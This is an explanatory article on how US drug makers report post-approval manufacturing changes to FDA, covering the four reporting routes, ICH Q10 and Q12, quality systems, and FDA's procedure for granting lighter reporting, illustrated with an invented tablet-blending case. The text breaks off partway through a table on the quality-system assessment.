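# Lighter reporting of manufacturing changes for drug makers with proven quality systems

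## How changes to an approved drug's manufacture are reported

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it also approves a way of making it. The company's application describes the ingredients, the factory, the sequence of steps and the tests that each batch must pass. Manufacturing usually changes after approval, because suppliers close, machines wear out, demand outgrows the plant or someone finds a better test. US law requires the company to tell FDA about many of these changes, and to wait for approval of the riskier ones before selling anything made the new way. A formal request to change an approved application is called a supplement. FDA's *Statement on the agency's ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue with ARB medications*, from August 2019, put the number of quality-related supplements at more than 5,000 a year.

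### Why a change can matter when the tests still pass

Every approved drug has a specification, which sets out the tests, the methods for running them and the limits that a batch must meet. A batch can meet all the limits and still differ from the medicine that FDA approved. One reason is that testing destroys the tablets, so manufacturers test very few of them. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. The larger problem is that the tests cover only what their designers thought to look for. A new solvent or a different reaction step can create an unexpected impurity that none of the tests is designed to detect.

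Something like this seems to have happened with valsartan, a common blood pressure drug. In 2018 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical (ZHP), a Chinese maker of the active ingredient, detected N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in it, according to DCAT's *FDA Updates Agency Investigation into Valsartan Impurities*. NDMA is a probable human carcinogen. FDA suspected that a change in ZHP's manufacturing process had introduced the impurity, PharmTech's *FDA Expands NDMA Investigation to All ARB Class Drugs* reported, and FDA's scientists developed a new test for it, which they shared with drug makers. Standard laboratory tests do not easily detect NDMA, and neither regulators nor industry had understood how it could form, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. At one point recalls covered more than half of all valsartan products, BioPharma Dive reported.

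The likely harm to any one patient was small. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer, and it said most patients' exposure was much lower. But the recall shows why regulators want process changes reported even when the finished product looks fine.

FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) is the agency's general guide to reporting changes. A new drug application (NDA) covers a new medicine, and an abbreviated one (ANDA) covers a generic. The FDA Group, a consultancy, notes that FDA's 2026 guidance for generic makers still refers to the 2004 guide. Under that guide, a company assessing a change first checks that the product still meets its specification. Depending on the change, it may also need to profile impurities, measure tablet hardness, compare how quickly the tablets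 dissolve, or test whether a new bottle lets in moisture. It then compares the product before and after the change. If the change has made the product worse in some respect, FDA recommends the strictest reporting route, even if a lighter one would normally apply.

### The four reporting routes

FDA first set out a risk-based approach to manufacturing changes in November 1995, in guidance on immediate-release products such as ordinary tablets. Congress wrote the approach into law in 1997 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on overhaul of its SUPAC guidelines*). FDA's regulation *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) later defined the detailed categories.

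The current rule is section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. The company classifies each change as having a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Moderate changes have two reporting routes, while substantial and minimal changes have one each. Moving work to a different site can fall under any of the four routes, so the examples below, all from FDA's 2004 guidance, are site moves.

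| Reporting category | Potential for harm | Example | What the company may do while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | Moving tablet production to a factory that FDA has never inspected for that type of operation | Sell nothing made with the change until FDA approves it |
| CBE-30 supplement | Moderate | Moving production of an ordinary tablet to a factory with a satisfactory inspection for that type of operation | Start selling 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects |
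| CBE-0 supplement | Moderate, in classes of change that FDA designates | Moving production of the final intermediate, the last compound before the active ingredient | Start selling as soon as FDA receives the supplement |
| Annual report | Minimal | Moving secondary packaging, such as putting filled bottles into cartons | Start selling at once and describe the change in the next annual report |

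CBE stands for "changes being effected". During the 30-day wait for a CBE-30 supplement, FDA can tell the company that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. Either message blocks sales of the changed product. If FDA raises neither objection, the company may start selling the product after the 30 days, even if the review is unfinished. FDA can later disapprove a supplement of either CBE type and order the company to stop distributing the product. A company waiting on a prior approval supplement can ask for a faster review if the delay threatens public health, as in a drug shortage, or would cause the company extraordinary hardship, as after a fire.

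A notification-only change is one that the company may put into use without prior approval, whether it reports the change in a CBE supplement or in the annual report. Under the eCFR text, the company must still assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it distributes the product, and even the annual report must contain the test data and the date of the change. The reporting route determines when FDA sees the evidence and whether medicine made with the change is already on sale by then.

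How a change is reported depends on the factory's record as well as the change itself. Moving cartoning to another site normally goes in the annual report, but FDA recommends a prior approval supplement if the new site lacks a satisfactory inspection for that work.

Companies can also arrange lighter reporting in advance. Before making a change, a company sends FDA a comparability protocol, which describes the kind of change, the tests the company will run and the results that would count as success. Once FDA approves the protocol, the company may be able to report a change of that kind under a lower category, because the agreed tests reduce the risk.

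FDA is reviewing parts of this system. In March 2026, it requested comments on the guidance series it began in 1995 (*Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry; Request for Comments*, 2026). Eglovitch reports that one question was whether newer international guidelines have overtaken the series or now conflict with it. FDA (2026) reopened the comment period in June.

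### Changes that the company only records

Companies make many changes without reporting them to FDA. A company can generally move production from one building to another on the same site without a report, with some exceptions, including some for sterile products. FDA's question-and-answer *Guidance for Industry* covers the case of a factory that was named in the original application but had not made the drug for five years. The company could restart production there without a report, provided it made no other change that required one. Companies manage and document these unreported changes in their own quality systems, where an inspector may later check them.

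Whether a company must report a change or only record it depends on the drug's established conditions. These are the legally binding details of the approval that the regulator considers necessary to assure quality, and changing any of them requires a report. This definition comes from *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), usually called ICH Q12 after the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and industry agree common guidelines. An application also contains supporting information, such as development studies, that explains and justifies the rest. Companies may propose their own list of established conditions. Where a company proposes none, FDA's *Implementation of Established Conditions as Described in ICH Q12* (2024) directs staff to use the regulations and existing guidance instead. The choice can affect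 how much a company must report. In *A Vision for ICH Q12*, Lo Surdo, Cauchon and colleagues (2021) describe how GSK reviewed 21 registered criteria for one purification step in making an antibody, classed seven as established conditions and left the other 14 to its own quality system.

The product lifecycle management (PLCM) document brings these details together, usually in a table. It lists the company's proposed established conditions, the reporting category for changing each one, any approved protocols for future changes, and any further work the company has promised. In the United States, it must also identify the sites that will use the conditions. FDA staff do not accept a vague entry such as "notification" and ask the company to name one of the four US routes. Lo Surdo and colleagues report that Pfizer's approved document moved changes to 18 non-critical settings in the last step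 of making an active ingredient from prior approval to no report. ICH Q12 allows this kind of flexibility only if the company's quality system is effective.

### Good manufacturing practice and the quality system

Current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) is the legal minimum for making drugs. The regulations cover the upkeep of buildings and equipment, staff training, raw materials, written procedures, laboratory testing and the investigation of faults. They leave companies much choice about method, but "current" means that companies must keep up to date, so equipment that was excellent 20 years ago may no longer be good enough. If a company breaks the rules, its drugs are legally "adulterated" even if they have no defects. FDA usually advises patients to keep taking such drugs because stopping treatment can be more dangerous.

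A pharmaceutical quality system (PQS) is the management system a company uses to direct and control quality. The international guideline ICH Q10 describes four elements of a PQS. Suppose a factory's tablets are slowly getting softer, though every batch is still within its limits.

- Monitoring of process performance and product quality is how the factory would notice the trend before a batch fails.
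- Corrective and preventive action deals with the cause, say a worn part in a tablet press. EUPATI's *Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)*, a training page for patients, separates the two halves: corrective action stops a problem from recurring, and preventive action stops it from occurring in the first place. Replacing the part is corrective. Checking the other presses, which have caused no trouble yet, is preventive.
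- Change management comes in if the factory decides to fit a part of a different design. Staff assess the risk, decide what data they need, work out whether FDA must hear about the change, approve or reject it, and check afterwards that it worked and did no damage elsewhere.
- Management review is the job of senior people, who look at whether the whole arrangement is working. ICH suggests that they track how promptly the company carries out changes, how often the quality unit turns proposals down, and whether anyone really does the follow-up checks.

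A factory can comply with CGMP without doing all of this well. It might investigate every failed batch properly, replace the worn part and pass its inspections, yet never review a year's results for signs of the next failure. FDA does not treat ICH Q10 as a CGMP requirement, so a company can comply without adopting it. Under ICH Q12, a site can also be in general compliance while it is still correcting deficiencies too minor for regulatory action. Maturity is how far a factory's practices go beyond the minimum, and FDA's voluntary quality management maturity (QMM) programme scores it from 1 to 5.

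### Who does what

Only the applicant, the company that holds the approval, may submit a supplement under eCFR's *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*. The factory that makes the drug or part of it often belongs to a contractor. The contractor knows the equipment best and may be the first to see that a process needs changing, but it has to tell the applicant instead of filing the supplement itself. ICH expects the contract between them to specify how the contractor does this.

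These chains can be long. In *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* (2018), Gottlieb and Woodcock, then the heads of FDA and its drug centre, traced several companies' valsartan products to a single ingredient factory. A year later FDA acted against Lantech, an Indian contractor that recovered used solvent for makers of valsartan's active ingredient, after inspectors found a related impurity in the recovered solvent. Lantech was at least two steps removed from the companies named on the bottles.

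FDA reviewers, whom the agency calls assessors, judge applications and supplements, including any established conditions that a company proposes. Inspectors, or investigators, go to the factories. FDA (2024) lists four types of inspection: routine surveillance, follow-up, for-cause (after a sign of trouble) and application-based. Reviewers cannot tell from a supplement whether the factory follows its own change procedures, so ICH Q12 calls for regulators to share inspection findings with them. It also calls for sharing PLCM documents with inspectors, who need the latest version to know which changes the company should have reported.

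At the end of a visit the investigator gives the site's management any written observations on a Form FDA 483. The investigator also proposes a classification, and the responsible FDA centre or compliance unit makes the final decision, which FDA's *Inspection Classification Definitions* warns may differ from the first. There are three possible verdicts, which FDA's *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions* defines:

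- No Action Indicated (NAI): the site is in an acceptable state of compliance.
- Voluntary Action Indicated (VAI): the inspector found objectionable conditions, but FDA is content to let the site correct them itself.
- Official Action Indicated (OAI): the site is in an unacceptable state of compliance.

FDA classifies each area of work it inspects, so one inspection can result in more than one classification. The agency calls an inspection a "snapshot in time" and does not endorse firms based on one. It publishes final classifications in a public database, which it updates weekly, but the database omits some preapproval inspections and all inspections that states conduct on FDA's behalf.

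## The proposal to ease reporting for companies with effective quality systems

FDA first proposed lighter reporting during a review of how it regulated drug manufacturing. It announced the review on 21 August 2002 as a two-year programme, according to its *Summary Progress Report*. That year, Janet Woodcock of FDA set the aim of an efficient, flexible industry that reliably made good drugs "without extensive regulatory oversight", as quoted in *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024).

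FDA accepted some of the blame for companies' reluctance to update their factories. Because so much about drug manufacturing had been uncertain, the agency had controlled almost every aspect of it, and companies had learned to avoid changes that might cause regulatory trouble. The regulatory hurdles were sometimes real and sometimes only perceived, according to FDA's *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), the final report of the review.

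FDA's remedy was to vary its oversight of changes, based partly on how well a company understood its product and process and partly on how robust its quality system was. A protein drug made by a complicated process might need more oversight. An older product whose critical settings nobody had identified might also need more, and FDA might ask for extra data or a comparability protocol in that case. A company that understood its process well could handle changes under its own change control. FDA also planned fewer or narrower inspections for firms with good process understanding and effective quality systems, and hoped that this would encourage other firms to follow.

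With the report, FDA issued a draft *Guidance for Industry* on quality systems, which it finalized in 2006 as *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations*. In the draft, FDA concluded that modern quality systems combined with process and product knowledge could handle many kinds of change "without the need for a regulatory submission". In the next sentence, it promised only that such companies should be able to make many improvements without a *prior* filing. Under the first promise, FDA might learn of a change only at an inspection, while under the second it would still receive a report, but not in advance. Later proposals also shift between the two.

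FDA also pursued the idea internationally. In November 2003, ICH agreed to develop a harmonised quality system, and FDA's 2004 report described what the agency wanted from the part that became ICH Q10. Regulators would spend less time on supplements and review only changes risky enough to justify it. Companies would no longer have to delay improvements while waiting for permission.

### The exchange in ICH Q10

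ICH finished Q10 in June 2008, and FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009) is the American edition. Most of it describes the quality system itself. The exchange is in Annex 1, a short table that pairs what a company demonstrates with the relief it might receive. In paraphrase:

| What the company demonstrates | What it may gain |
|---|---|
| Compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP) | Nothing new: oversight stays as it is |
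| An effective PQS, including effective management of quality risks | Inspections that depend more on risk |
| Understanding of the product and process, including effective management of quality risks | Quality assessment based more on science; new ways to show that a process works reliably; release of batches on measurements taken during production |
| Both an effective PQS and understanding of the product and process | All of the above, and processes for post-approval changes that depend more on science and risk |

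Easier post-approval changes appear only in the last row, which covers companies with both an effective PQS and a good understanding of their product.

The factory whose tablets were getting softer illustrates the reason. Suppose it wants to run a new press faster. If nobody knows how press speed affects how tablets dissolve, the staff can follow every step of the change procedure and still be guessing about the result. Even if the development team has mapped that relationship, a fault can go unnoticed for months if the factory never does its follow-up checks.

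The two kinds of evidence may also come from different companies. FDA expects a company to demonstrate an effective PQS mainly at the site level, where inspectors can normally evaluate it, but knowledge of the product often begins in the applicant's development laboratories. If a contractor makes the drug, the applicant may hold most of that knowledge while the contractor runs the factory.

Annex 1 of ICH Q10 does not commit regulators to any action. A note above its table calls the contents "potential opportunities" and leaves the actual process to each region. The table's last row does not specify a reporting category, and ICH Q10 does not set a threshold for an "effective" quality system.

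### What ICH Q12 requires of the quality system

ICH endorsed a concept paper for Q12 in September 2014, published a draft in November 2017 and adopted the final text two years later. The draft received over 600 comments, according to *ICH Q12* by Zavialov, Thomas and colleagues (2020). One of the main disputes concerned a passage warning that parts of the guideline were not fully compatible with the law in some regions. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline Q12* (2019), European trade associations said they could not see how selective adoption would reduce the burden. Zavialov and colleagues attribute the passage partly to money, since fewer submissions would mean fewer fees for some regulators. ICH replaced the passage with a request that regulators publish how they would implement the guideline.

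The final text sets rules for the quality system in chapters 6 and 7 and describes good change management in Appendix 2. ICH chose verbs of very different strength for the rules and the description.

| Matter | Key words in ICH Q12 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| An effective PQS that complies with local GMP, across the whole supply chain | "is necessary" | Condition |
| Robust change management across all sites, including contractors | "is necessary" | Condition |
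| A special inspection of the PQS before a company uses the guideline | "not the intent" | Not a condition |
| Deficiencies that affect change management | "may result in restrictions" | Left to the regulator |
| A critical failure of a PQS anywhere in the supply chain | "may impact" use of the tools; the company "should communicate" it | Left to the regulator; recommendation to the company |
| Reviewers' access to the conclusions of inspections | "should be available" | Recommendation to regulators |
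| Contact between regulators in different regions, for example about critical failures | "is encouraged" | Aspiration |
| Fewer submissions after approval | "could also result" | Aspiration |

The main condition is an effective PQS, which chapter 6 of Q12 makes necessary to support use of the guideline's tools. Chapter 1 is a little weaker. It calls the PQS necessary "to gain full benefit", which could mean that a company without one may still gain something. Chapter 1 also makes the amount of flexibility depend on local law, understanding of the product and process, and the management of quality risks, so Q12 keeps the double test from Annex 1.

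The parts of ICH Q10 that go beyond local GMP are optional, as FDA states in its edition. But Q12 requires any company that wants to use its tools to have an effective PQS "as described in ICH Q10", so a company can ignore those parts only if it accepts ordinary reporting.

Appendix 2 is the closest that ICH comes to describing an effective system for managing changes. For the new tablet press, it would mean roughly this:

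- Before deciding, staff work out what the press could affect, including details that are not established conditions. They also consider the risk of keeping the old press.
- They decide what data they need and fix the acceptance criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust the target to fit the results.
- Manufacturing, quality and regulatory staff take part in the decision, and someone files a report if the change needs one.
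- Before the new press goes into use, staff check that the change still matches the plan and that the data meet the criteria. If the data miss the criteria or an unexpected risk appears, they find ways to reduce the risk.
- Afterwards they confirm that the press solved the problem without creating another, and add what they learned to the regular review of the product.
- Inspectors can examine the whole system.

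ICH described most of these points without using "must" or setting a pass mark. A company could have a written procedure for each one and still carry them all out badly. The drug maker Emergent BioSolutions had asked ICH to stress the PQS throughout the guideline and move this material to the front, according to the European Medicines Agency's collection of comments, but ICH left it at the back.

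A company can use Q12 without first passing a special inspection of its quality system. Routine inspections continue, and a regulator may restrict the flexibility Q12 allows if an inspection or the company itself reveals a serious weakness. In practice, the requirement for an effective quality system excludes companies that fail but not those that do just well enough.

### Why a strong internal check might replace an external one

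ICH and FDA state the conclusion more often than the reasoning. The argument can be put in five steps.

1. A change harms patients only if it introduces a flaw and nobody catches the flaw before the medicine reaches them.
2. The chance of a flaw depends on the change and on how well the company foresees its effects. The chance of catching one depends on how well the company tests the changed product and watches it afterwards.
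3. Prior approval adds one more chance to catch the flaw. The reviewer works largely from data that the company has produced.
4. The more flaws the company catches, the fewer remain for the reviewer to find, so the review is worth less.
5. Review also has costs, because an improvement that waits for approval protects nobody. Once those costs exceed the value of the flaws that review would catch, a later report or an internal record is better.

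A simple calculation shows how much depends on the fourth step. If *p* is the share of changes that contain a flaw, *c* the share of flaws that the company catches, and *r* the share of the rest that the reviewer catches, then the share of changes that bring a flaw to patients is *p*(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). As an invented example, suppose two companies each make 1,000 changes, of which 20 are flawed, and the reviewer catches half the flaws the companies miss. A weak company that catches half its flaws sends ten to the reviewer, and five reach patients. A strong company that catches 95 per cent sends one, so an average of half a flaw reaches patients with review and one without it. Patients of the strong company would be safer without prior review than patients of the weak company with it, and the reviewer could spend the time saved on the weak company.

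The calculation leaves out how serious each flaw is. For a sterile injection, half a flaw in 1,000 changes may be too many.

There is good evidence that review is slow, at least worldwide. Vinther and colleagues collected data from 18 large companies on 146,550 approvals of changes between 2019 and 2021 in countries that required prior approval. About 28 per cent took more than six months. Only one of 156 countries approved every change within six months, and approval in every country where a product is sold usually takes three to five years. Until the last country approves the change, the company must also keep making the old version. One of the paper's contributors recalls a year in which a vaccine maker produced 83 batches to 55 variations.

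These figures are weaker evidence for changing FDA's rules. They count the same change once for each country that approved it, and the countries are anonymous, so the figures don't show how quickly FDA acted. Even if FDA dropped prior approval for a change, a company that sells worldwide would still have to wait for the slowest regulators.

Vinther and colleagues also mention an informal survey in which major vaccine makers said that regulators approved over 99 per cent of their prior-approval changes. This suggests that *r* is small. But companies prepare changes more carefully when they know that a reviewer will read the file, and the survey cannot show how many poor changes they dropped for that reason. It also cannot show how the changes that were not approved would have affected patients.

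### Where the substitution can fail

#### Shared blind spots

The formula treats *c* and *r* as fixed numbers, but the benefit of prior review depends on whether the company and the reviewer miss the same things. Almost everyone missed the impurity in valsartan. Prior review adds little protection against a danger that no reviewer knows to look for. A report of the change is still useful, because once someone finds the problem, the regulator can use the report to work out which products to examine first.

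A stronger reason to keep the reviewer is that a company can overlook risks in its own changes. The people who design a change often help list its risks, using the same development studies. A reviewer who has seen a similar process fail elsewhere may think of a question that nobody in the company would ask. A better procedure does not necessarily fix this, since the team can complete every step and still miss the same risk each time.

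#### Commercial pressure

A company benefits from making changes quickly, so it has a reason to judge a doubtful change harmless, particularly when that judgement also determines whether it must tell the regulator. Regulations require an independent quality unit partly for this reason. If the unit rarely rejects a change, however, staff may be proposing only good changes, or the unit may have stopped objecting.

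#### Turnover of staff

A company could keep lighter reporting after losing the people whose knowledge justified it. An engineer may know that one setting must never be changed in humid weather but not have written it down. FDA lists changes of ownership and of business objectives among the things managers *can* monitor for their effect on the quality system, and when a product is sold, managers should make sure that the essential information is transferred with it. Yet Appendix 2 of Q12 confirms that regulators do not require a formal system for managing knowledge. A company might qualify for relief with an experienced team, lose half the team in a merger and keep the same reporting categories until an inspection or a failure exposes the loss.

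So the argument for lighter reporting is strongest for changes that a company can test thoroughly and reverse easily, at a site with stable staff and ownership, and weakest for changes whose worst effects nobody has thought to measure.

### The One-Voice-of-Quality papers

The drug industry has itself tried to define an effective PQS. Quality heads from more than 20 companies, including GSK, Novartis, Pfizer and Teva, sponsored a series of papers under the name One-Voice-of-Quality. *Industry One-Voice-of-Quality (1VQ) Solutions* (Ramnarine, Vinther et al., 2020) sets out the standard approach. It criticizes regulators for issuing no guidance since 2008 on how to measure or demonstrate an effective PQS, and for ignoring PQS effectiveness when they judged individual changes. It does recommend a checklist from PIC/S, an association of national inspectorates, that both companies and inspectors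 can use.

Under their approach, a GMP certificate is only a starting point. The company must also show that its quality system notices reasons to change, responds to them and checks that the response worked. It might use control charts to spot a drift in the process before a batch fails, for example, or take extra samples after a major change. Each proposed change goes through four steps:

1. **Proposal.** Staff ask what might go wrong and whether the change could affect quality, safety, efficacy or a legal duty. If the answer to all of that is no, they record why and manage the change internally, with no report.
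2. **Evaluation.** If the answer is yes or maybe, experts assess the risks in detail. They ask, for instance, whether the change could introduce contamination, make the product less stable or affect another product. High-risk changes go to the regulator for prior approval, and moderate- and low-risk changes become notifications.
3. **Implementation.** The company makes the change, with whatever controls the assessment called for.
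4. **Review and closure.** Staff check the remaining risks and any unexpected effects, then keep watching through routine monitoring.

At a minimum, a change should leave the product no riskier than before. Ramnarine and colleagues do not suggest that a company's own rating overrides the law. Where local rules require a stricter route, the company has to plan how to comply.

They also suggest measures that managers might track, such as changes that missed their objectives, changes that caused unintended harm, recurring faults and drug shortages. A more troubling suggestion is the percentage of changes that the company handles internally without prior approval. That figure would rise if the company understood its processes better, but also if staff became more generous in their ratings. A manager who sets a target for it adds to the commercial pressure that the quality system is supposed to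 resist.

The paper is a commentary from companies that would benefit from lighter reporting. It describes a sensible system but reports no results showing that companies with one make fewer bad changes.

#### A replacement laboratory instrument

*Effective Management of Post-Approval Changes in the Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)* (Ramnarine, Rolke and O'Donnell, 2020) applies the approach to laboratory equipment. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug on a liquid chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its components, and the vendor stops making parts for it. Some approved applications name the exact brand, model or software version. If the application does so without adding "or equivalent", the company may need approval in some countries before switching to the successor model. Meanwhile, the old machine may break down and delay the release of batches.

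The proposal covers only "like for like" instrument replacements. The new instrument must not change the test method, its principle, its settings, the limits that the drug must meet or the routine checks that the test is working. The method must not need full revalidation, and the company must show that the old and new instruments are equivalent. A machine that automates a manual step can also qualify if it copies the core of that step.

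The company enters the replacement in its change system and asks the questions from the first step. It concludes that the new instrument will not affect quality, safety or efficacy, so the company does not need to do a detailed risk assessment. Staff check that the instrument is correctly installed, operates properly and performs well in use. They document the comparison with the old instrument and update the procedures for testing and maintenance. The laboratory can then use the new instrument straight away. The company corrects the model name in the application when it next submits a change. The replacement no longer needs prior approval or its own report, and the wait falls from years to weeks or months.

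This seems right for most such replacements, but it is an easy case. Ramnarine and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may not need the downgrade, and they argue that no rule required applicants to register model numbers. Much of the delay therefore comes from applications that contained too much detail. Any competent laboratory should be able to install a chromatograph properly, so the case shows little about what an exceptional quality system adds.

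The first screen could also miss a mistake. A replacement counts as "like for like" partly because the company has judged it equivalent, and it then skips the detailed risk assessment that might have found a difference. Suppose the new machine's software measures very small peaks slightly differently. If staff compare the machines using ordinary good batches, which contain almost none of a certain impurity, the results will match. The difference will matter only when a bad batch arrives. Including samples with added impurity would be a simple safeguard, and a reviewer might well ask for it.

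A later case in the series covered changes that posed a very low risk, according to PharmTech (2022). Instead of seeking prior approval for them, the company would notify the regulator after putting them into use.

### Relief for something that companies already owe

GMP rules in some regions already require much of what ICH Q10 recommends for a manufacturing site's PQS, as FDA acknowledges. Lighter reporting then looks like a reward for obeying the law. It could even suggest that companies without it are free to run a poor quality system.

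Annex 1 of ICH Q10 partly answers the objection, because a company that only complies with GMP stays under the existing rules. Lighter reporting of changes requires both an effective PQS and an understanding of the product and process that many compliant companies lack. The objection also has less force in the United States, where the parts of Q10 that go beyond GMP are optional.

A better reply is that regulators can justify lighter reporting without treating it as a reward. Prior approval exists to catch flaws that the company misses, so it is less useful when the company misses very few, whether the company improved out of ambition or because the law required it. Regulators already reason this way when they allow lighter reporting for moving work to a factory that has had a satisfactory inspection, although every factory must meet that standard anyway.

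Both replies depend on being able to tell an effective PQS from an ordinary one, and ICH Q12 is weaker than Annex 1 on this point. Annex 1 requires the company to demonstrate that its PQS is effective, while Q12 requires an effective PQS but no special inspection to confirm it. Unless a regulator adds its own test, a company with an average quality system and a well-understood product may get the same flexibility as one with an excellent system. In that case, the proposal gives companies little reason to improve their quality systems beyond what inspectors will accept.

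Industry's complaint is almost the opposite. Vinther and colleagues argue that two decades of conditions have mostly produced more paperwork, without improving flexibility. That may be true of the worldwide system, but it is too bleak for the United States, where FDA has agreed to some real reductions in reporting, such as those in Pfizer's approved document.

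## How FDA grants and withdraws flexible reporting

Since 29 November 2024, FDA staff have handled requests for lighter reporting under MAPP 5018.3, a procedure in the agency's Manual of Policies and Procedures (MAPP). It covers how reviewers should judge the established conditions and reporting categories that a company proposes, and what to do if one of the factories later has problems. One group of reviewers judges the science, and an assessor from another office judges the factory's quality system. The company has to prove its scientific case, but FDA accepts the quality system unless the agency already knows of a problem.

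The procedure is still in its original version, apart from an administrative update on the day it took effect. FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* lists it without a revision number. *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), the agency's June instructions for inspecting factories before approval, still refers reviewers to it.

The matching guidance for companies is still a draft. FDA published it as *ICH Q12: Implementation Considerations for FDA-Regulated Products* in May 2021. FDA had received 11 comments by the July deadline and reopened the comment period in September, according to RAPS's *FDA extends comment period on ICH Q12 guidance* (2021). FDA's web page for the draft is still marked "Not for implementation". FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, lists no final version, and its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists no revised draft among this year's plans.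 Companies can use Q12 anyway, because FDA adopted the guideline itself in 2021. But the MAPP is addressed to FDA staff, so companies still lack final advice on some points, such as what to submit when they add a factory.

### The company's proposal

In an invented example, Alder Pharma holds the approval for a tablet that a contractor, Birch Manufacturing, makes. The approved process blends the powder for 15 to 25 minutes, but Birch may need to blend for longer in future. In this example, the ordinary rules would require Alder to file a CBE-30 supplement to raise the upper limit. Alder wants to report any increase in the limit, to a maximum of 30 minutes, in its annual report instead.

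The blending range comes from a sample PLCM document in FDA's draft guidance. The sample shows how finely a company can divide up a single step:

| Established condition | How the company would report a change |
|---|---|
| Order of the main steps: blending, roller compaction, tablet compression, coating | Prior approval supplement |
| Principle of mixing: diffusion | Prior approval supplement |
| Type of equipment: V-blender | Annual report, if the new equipment works on the same principle |
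| Batch size: 200 kg | Annual report for an increase of up to ten times, CBE-0 beyond that |
| Blend speed of 10–20 rpm and blend time of 15–25 minutes | CBE-30 |

Alder's request would split the last row, so that a small increase in blend time had its own, lighter category.

A company can propose established conditions in a new application or, for a drug already on sale, in a prior approval supplement. The supplement is the slowest route, so Alder has to use it once to get a faster one for later changes. The proposal can cover the whole manufacturing section or a single step. If Alder proposes conditions only for blending, it should list all the established conditions for that step and confirm that changes to the other steps will follow the ordinary rules.

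Alder announces the proposal in its cover letter. In the PLCM document, it points reviewers to the justification for each condition and gives the FDA identification number of each factory that will use the conditions. A factory that makes the tablet but is not on the list stays under the ordinary rules.

The maker of an active ingredient may keep details of its process from the applicant by putting them in a drug master file, a confidential file that FDA can consult when it reviews an application. The applicant can propose conditions for that ingredient only if the maker shares enough information. FDA advises the applicant to tell the maker, after approval, which conditions apply.

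A proposal for an old product also carries the risk that reviewers will notice where the application falls short of current expectations. For example, the specification may have no limit for an impurity that the company should control. Reviewers can then ask the company to update the parts of the application related to its proposal. A company whose product sells steadily and rarely changes might reasonably decide not to submit a proposal.

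### The scientific review

Reviewers want to know how the company chose its established conditions and why it left out others that FDA would normally include. The company can support its choices with development studies, similar products, commercial production or general scientific principles. Suppose Alder's studies covered blend times from 10 to 40 minutes. The drug was evenly mixed after 12 minutes, and the tablets dissolved normally up to 35 minutes, after which the lubricant in the powder began to slow dissolution. Those results make a fairly good case for allowing increases up to 30 minutes.

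For each setting, reviewers look at how badly an error could harm patients and whether the company's studies covered the variation it should expect in the factory. A company cannot rate a setting as less important solely because it controls that setting tightly. For example, an accurate blender timer makes an error less likely, but the tablets would be just as poor if the timer failed.

A setting can be critical and still qualify for lighter reporting. According to *FDA sees different tactics were successful in established conditions pilot* (Eglovitch, 2021), FDA's Christopher Downey drew this lesson, among others, from the agency's pilot of the scheme. Blend time matters to Alder's tablet, for example, but a small increase well inside the range Alder studied may carry little risk.

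If a company proposes the reporting category that the ordinary rules require, reviewers need not examine it further. For a lighter category, they consider the risk of the change and whether other settings would have to change with it. If Birch could blend for longer only by also slowing the blender, Alder would have to justify both. The category can also differ between the two ends of a range. Alder might keep the CBE-30 route for shorter blending, which could leave the drug unevenly spread through the powder.

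Established conditions cannot override CGMP. FDA gives the example of a company that proposes to skip the laboratory work needed to confirm a drug's identity and strength before release. When a proposal has less serious problems, reviewers usually negotiate, and may ask for more data, a narrower range or an extra condition.

The company has a strong incentive to give way because the team cannot recommend approval until it accepts the proposed conditions and categories. If the two sides still disagree at the end of the review, FDA lists the problem in a complete response letter, where it gives its reasons for not approving the application as it stands. A disagreement about how to report a future change in blend time could therefore delay the launch of a new medicine.

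### The assessment of the quality system

FDA first checks every factory where the company will use the conditions. Reviewers flag a site that does not comply with CGMP or has a poor history, such as a move from OAI to VAI in the past five years or repeated cases in which staff recommended OAI but FDA settled on VAI.

FDA does the separate PQS assessment only if the company asks for more flexibility than the regulations and current guidance allow. That can mean fewer established conditions than usual, lighter reporting categories or both. By the middle of the review, the reviewers must tell the Office of Quality Surveillance which factories the request involves. If Alder had listed only the ordinary conditions and categories, FDA would have checked Birch's compliance but not assessed its PQS.

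This trigger depends on how strict the ordinary rules are, and they may soon change. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH*, FDA is reconsidering its general guidance on post-approval changes, and PhRMA, the trade group for makers of new drugs, wants the new version to allow more flexible categories based on prior knowledge and manufacturing experience. If FDA agreed, some of the relief that companies now have to request would be available to everyone, with no PQS assessment unless FDA added one.

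The assessor from the Office of Quality Surveillance works from existing records, including those from completed inspections and remote assessments of a site's records or operations. In the draft guidance, FDA also mentions inspections by foreign regulators that it considers capable. If Birch is classified as OAI, or is still correcting problems after moving from OAI to VAI, the assessor can ask FDA's compliance staff what remains to be done.

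The procedure gives examples of findings that count against a site, and it treats missing information differently:

| What the records show | Effect on the request |
|---|---|
| Failures of data integrity | Doubt about the established conditions |
| Hazards or product changes that the site never assessed through change management | Doubt about the lighter reporting categories |
| Failure to follow the site's own change procedures | Doubt about the lighter reporting categories |
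| Too little information to judge parts of the PQS | Should not limit the request on its own |

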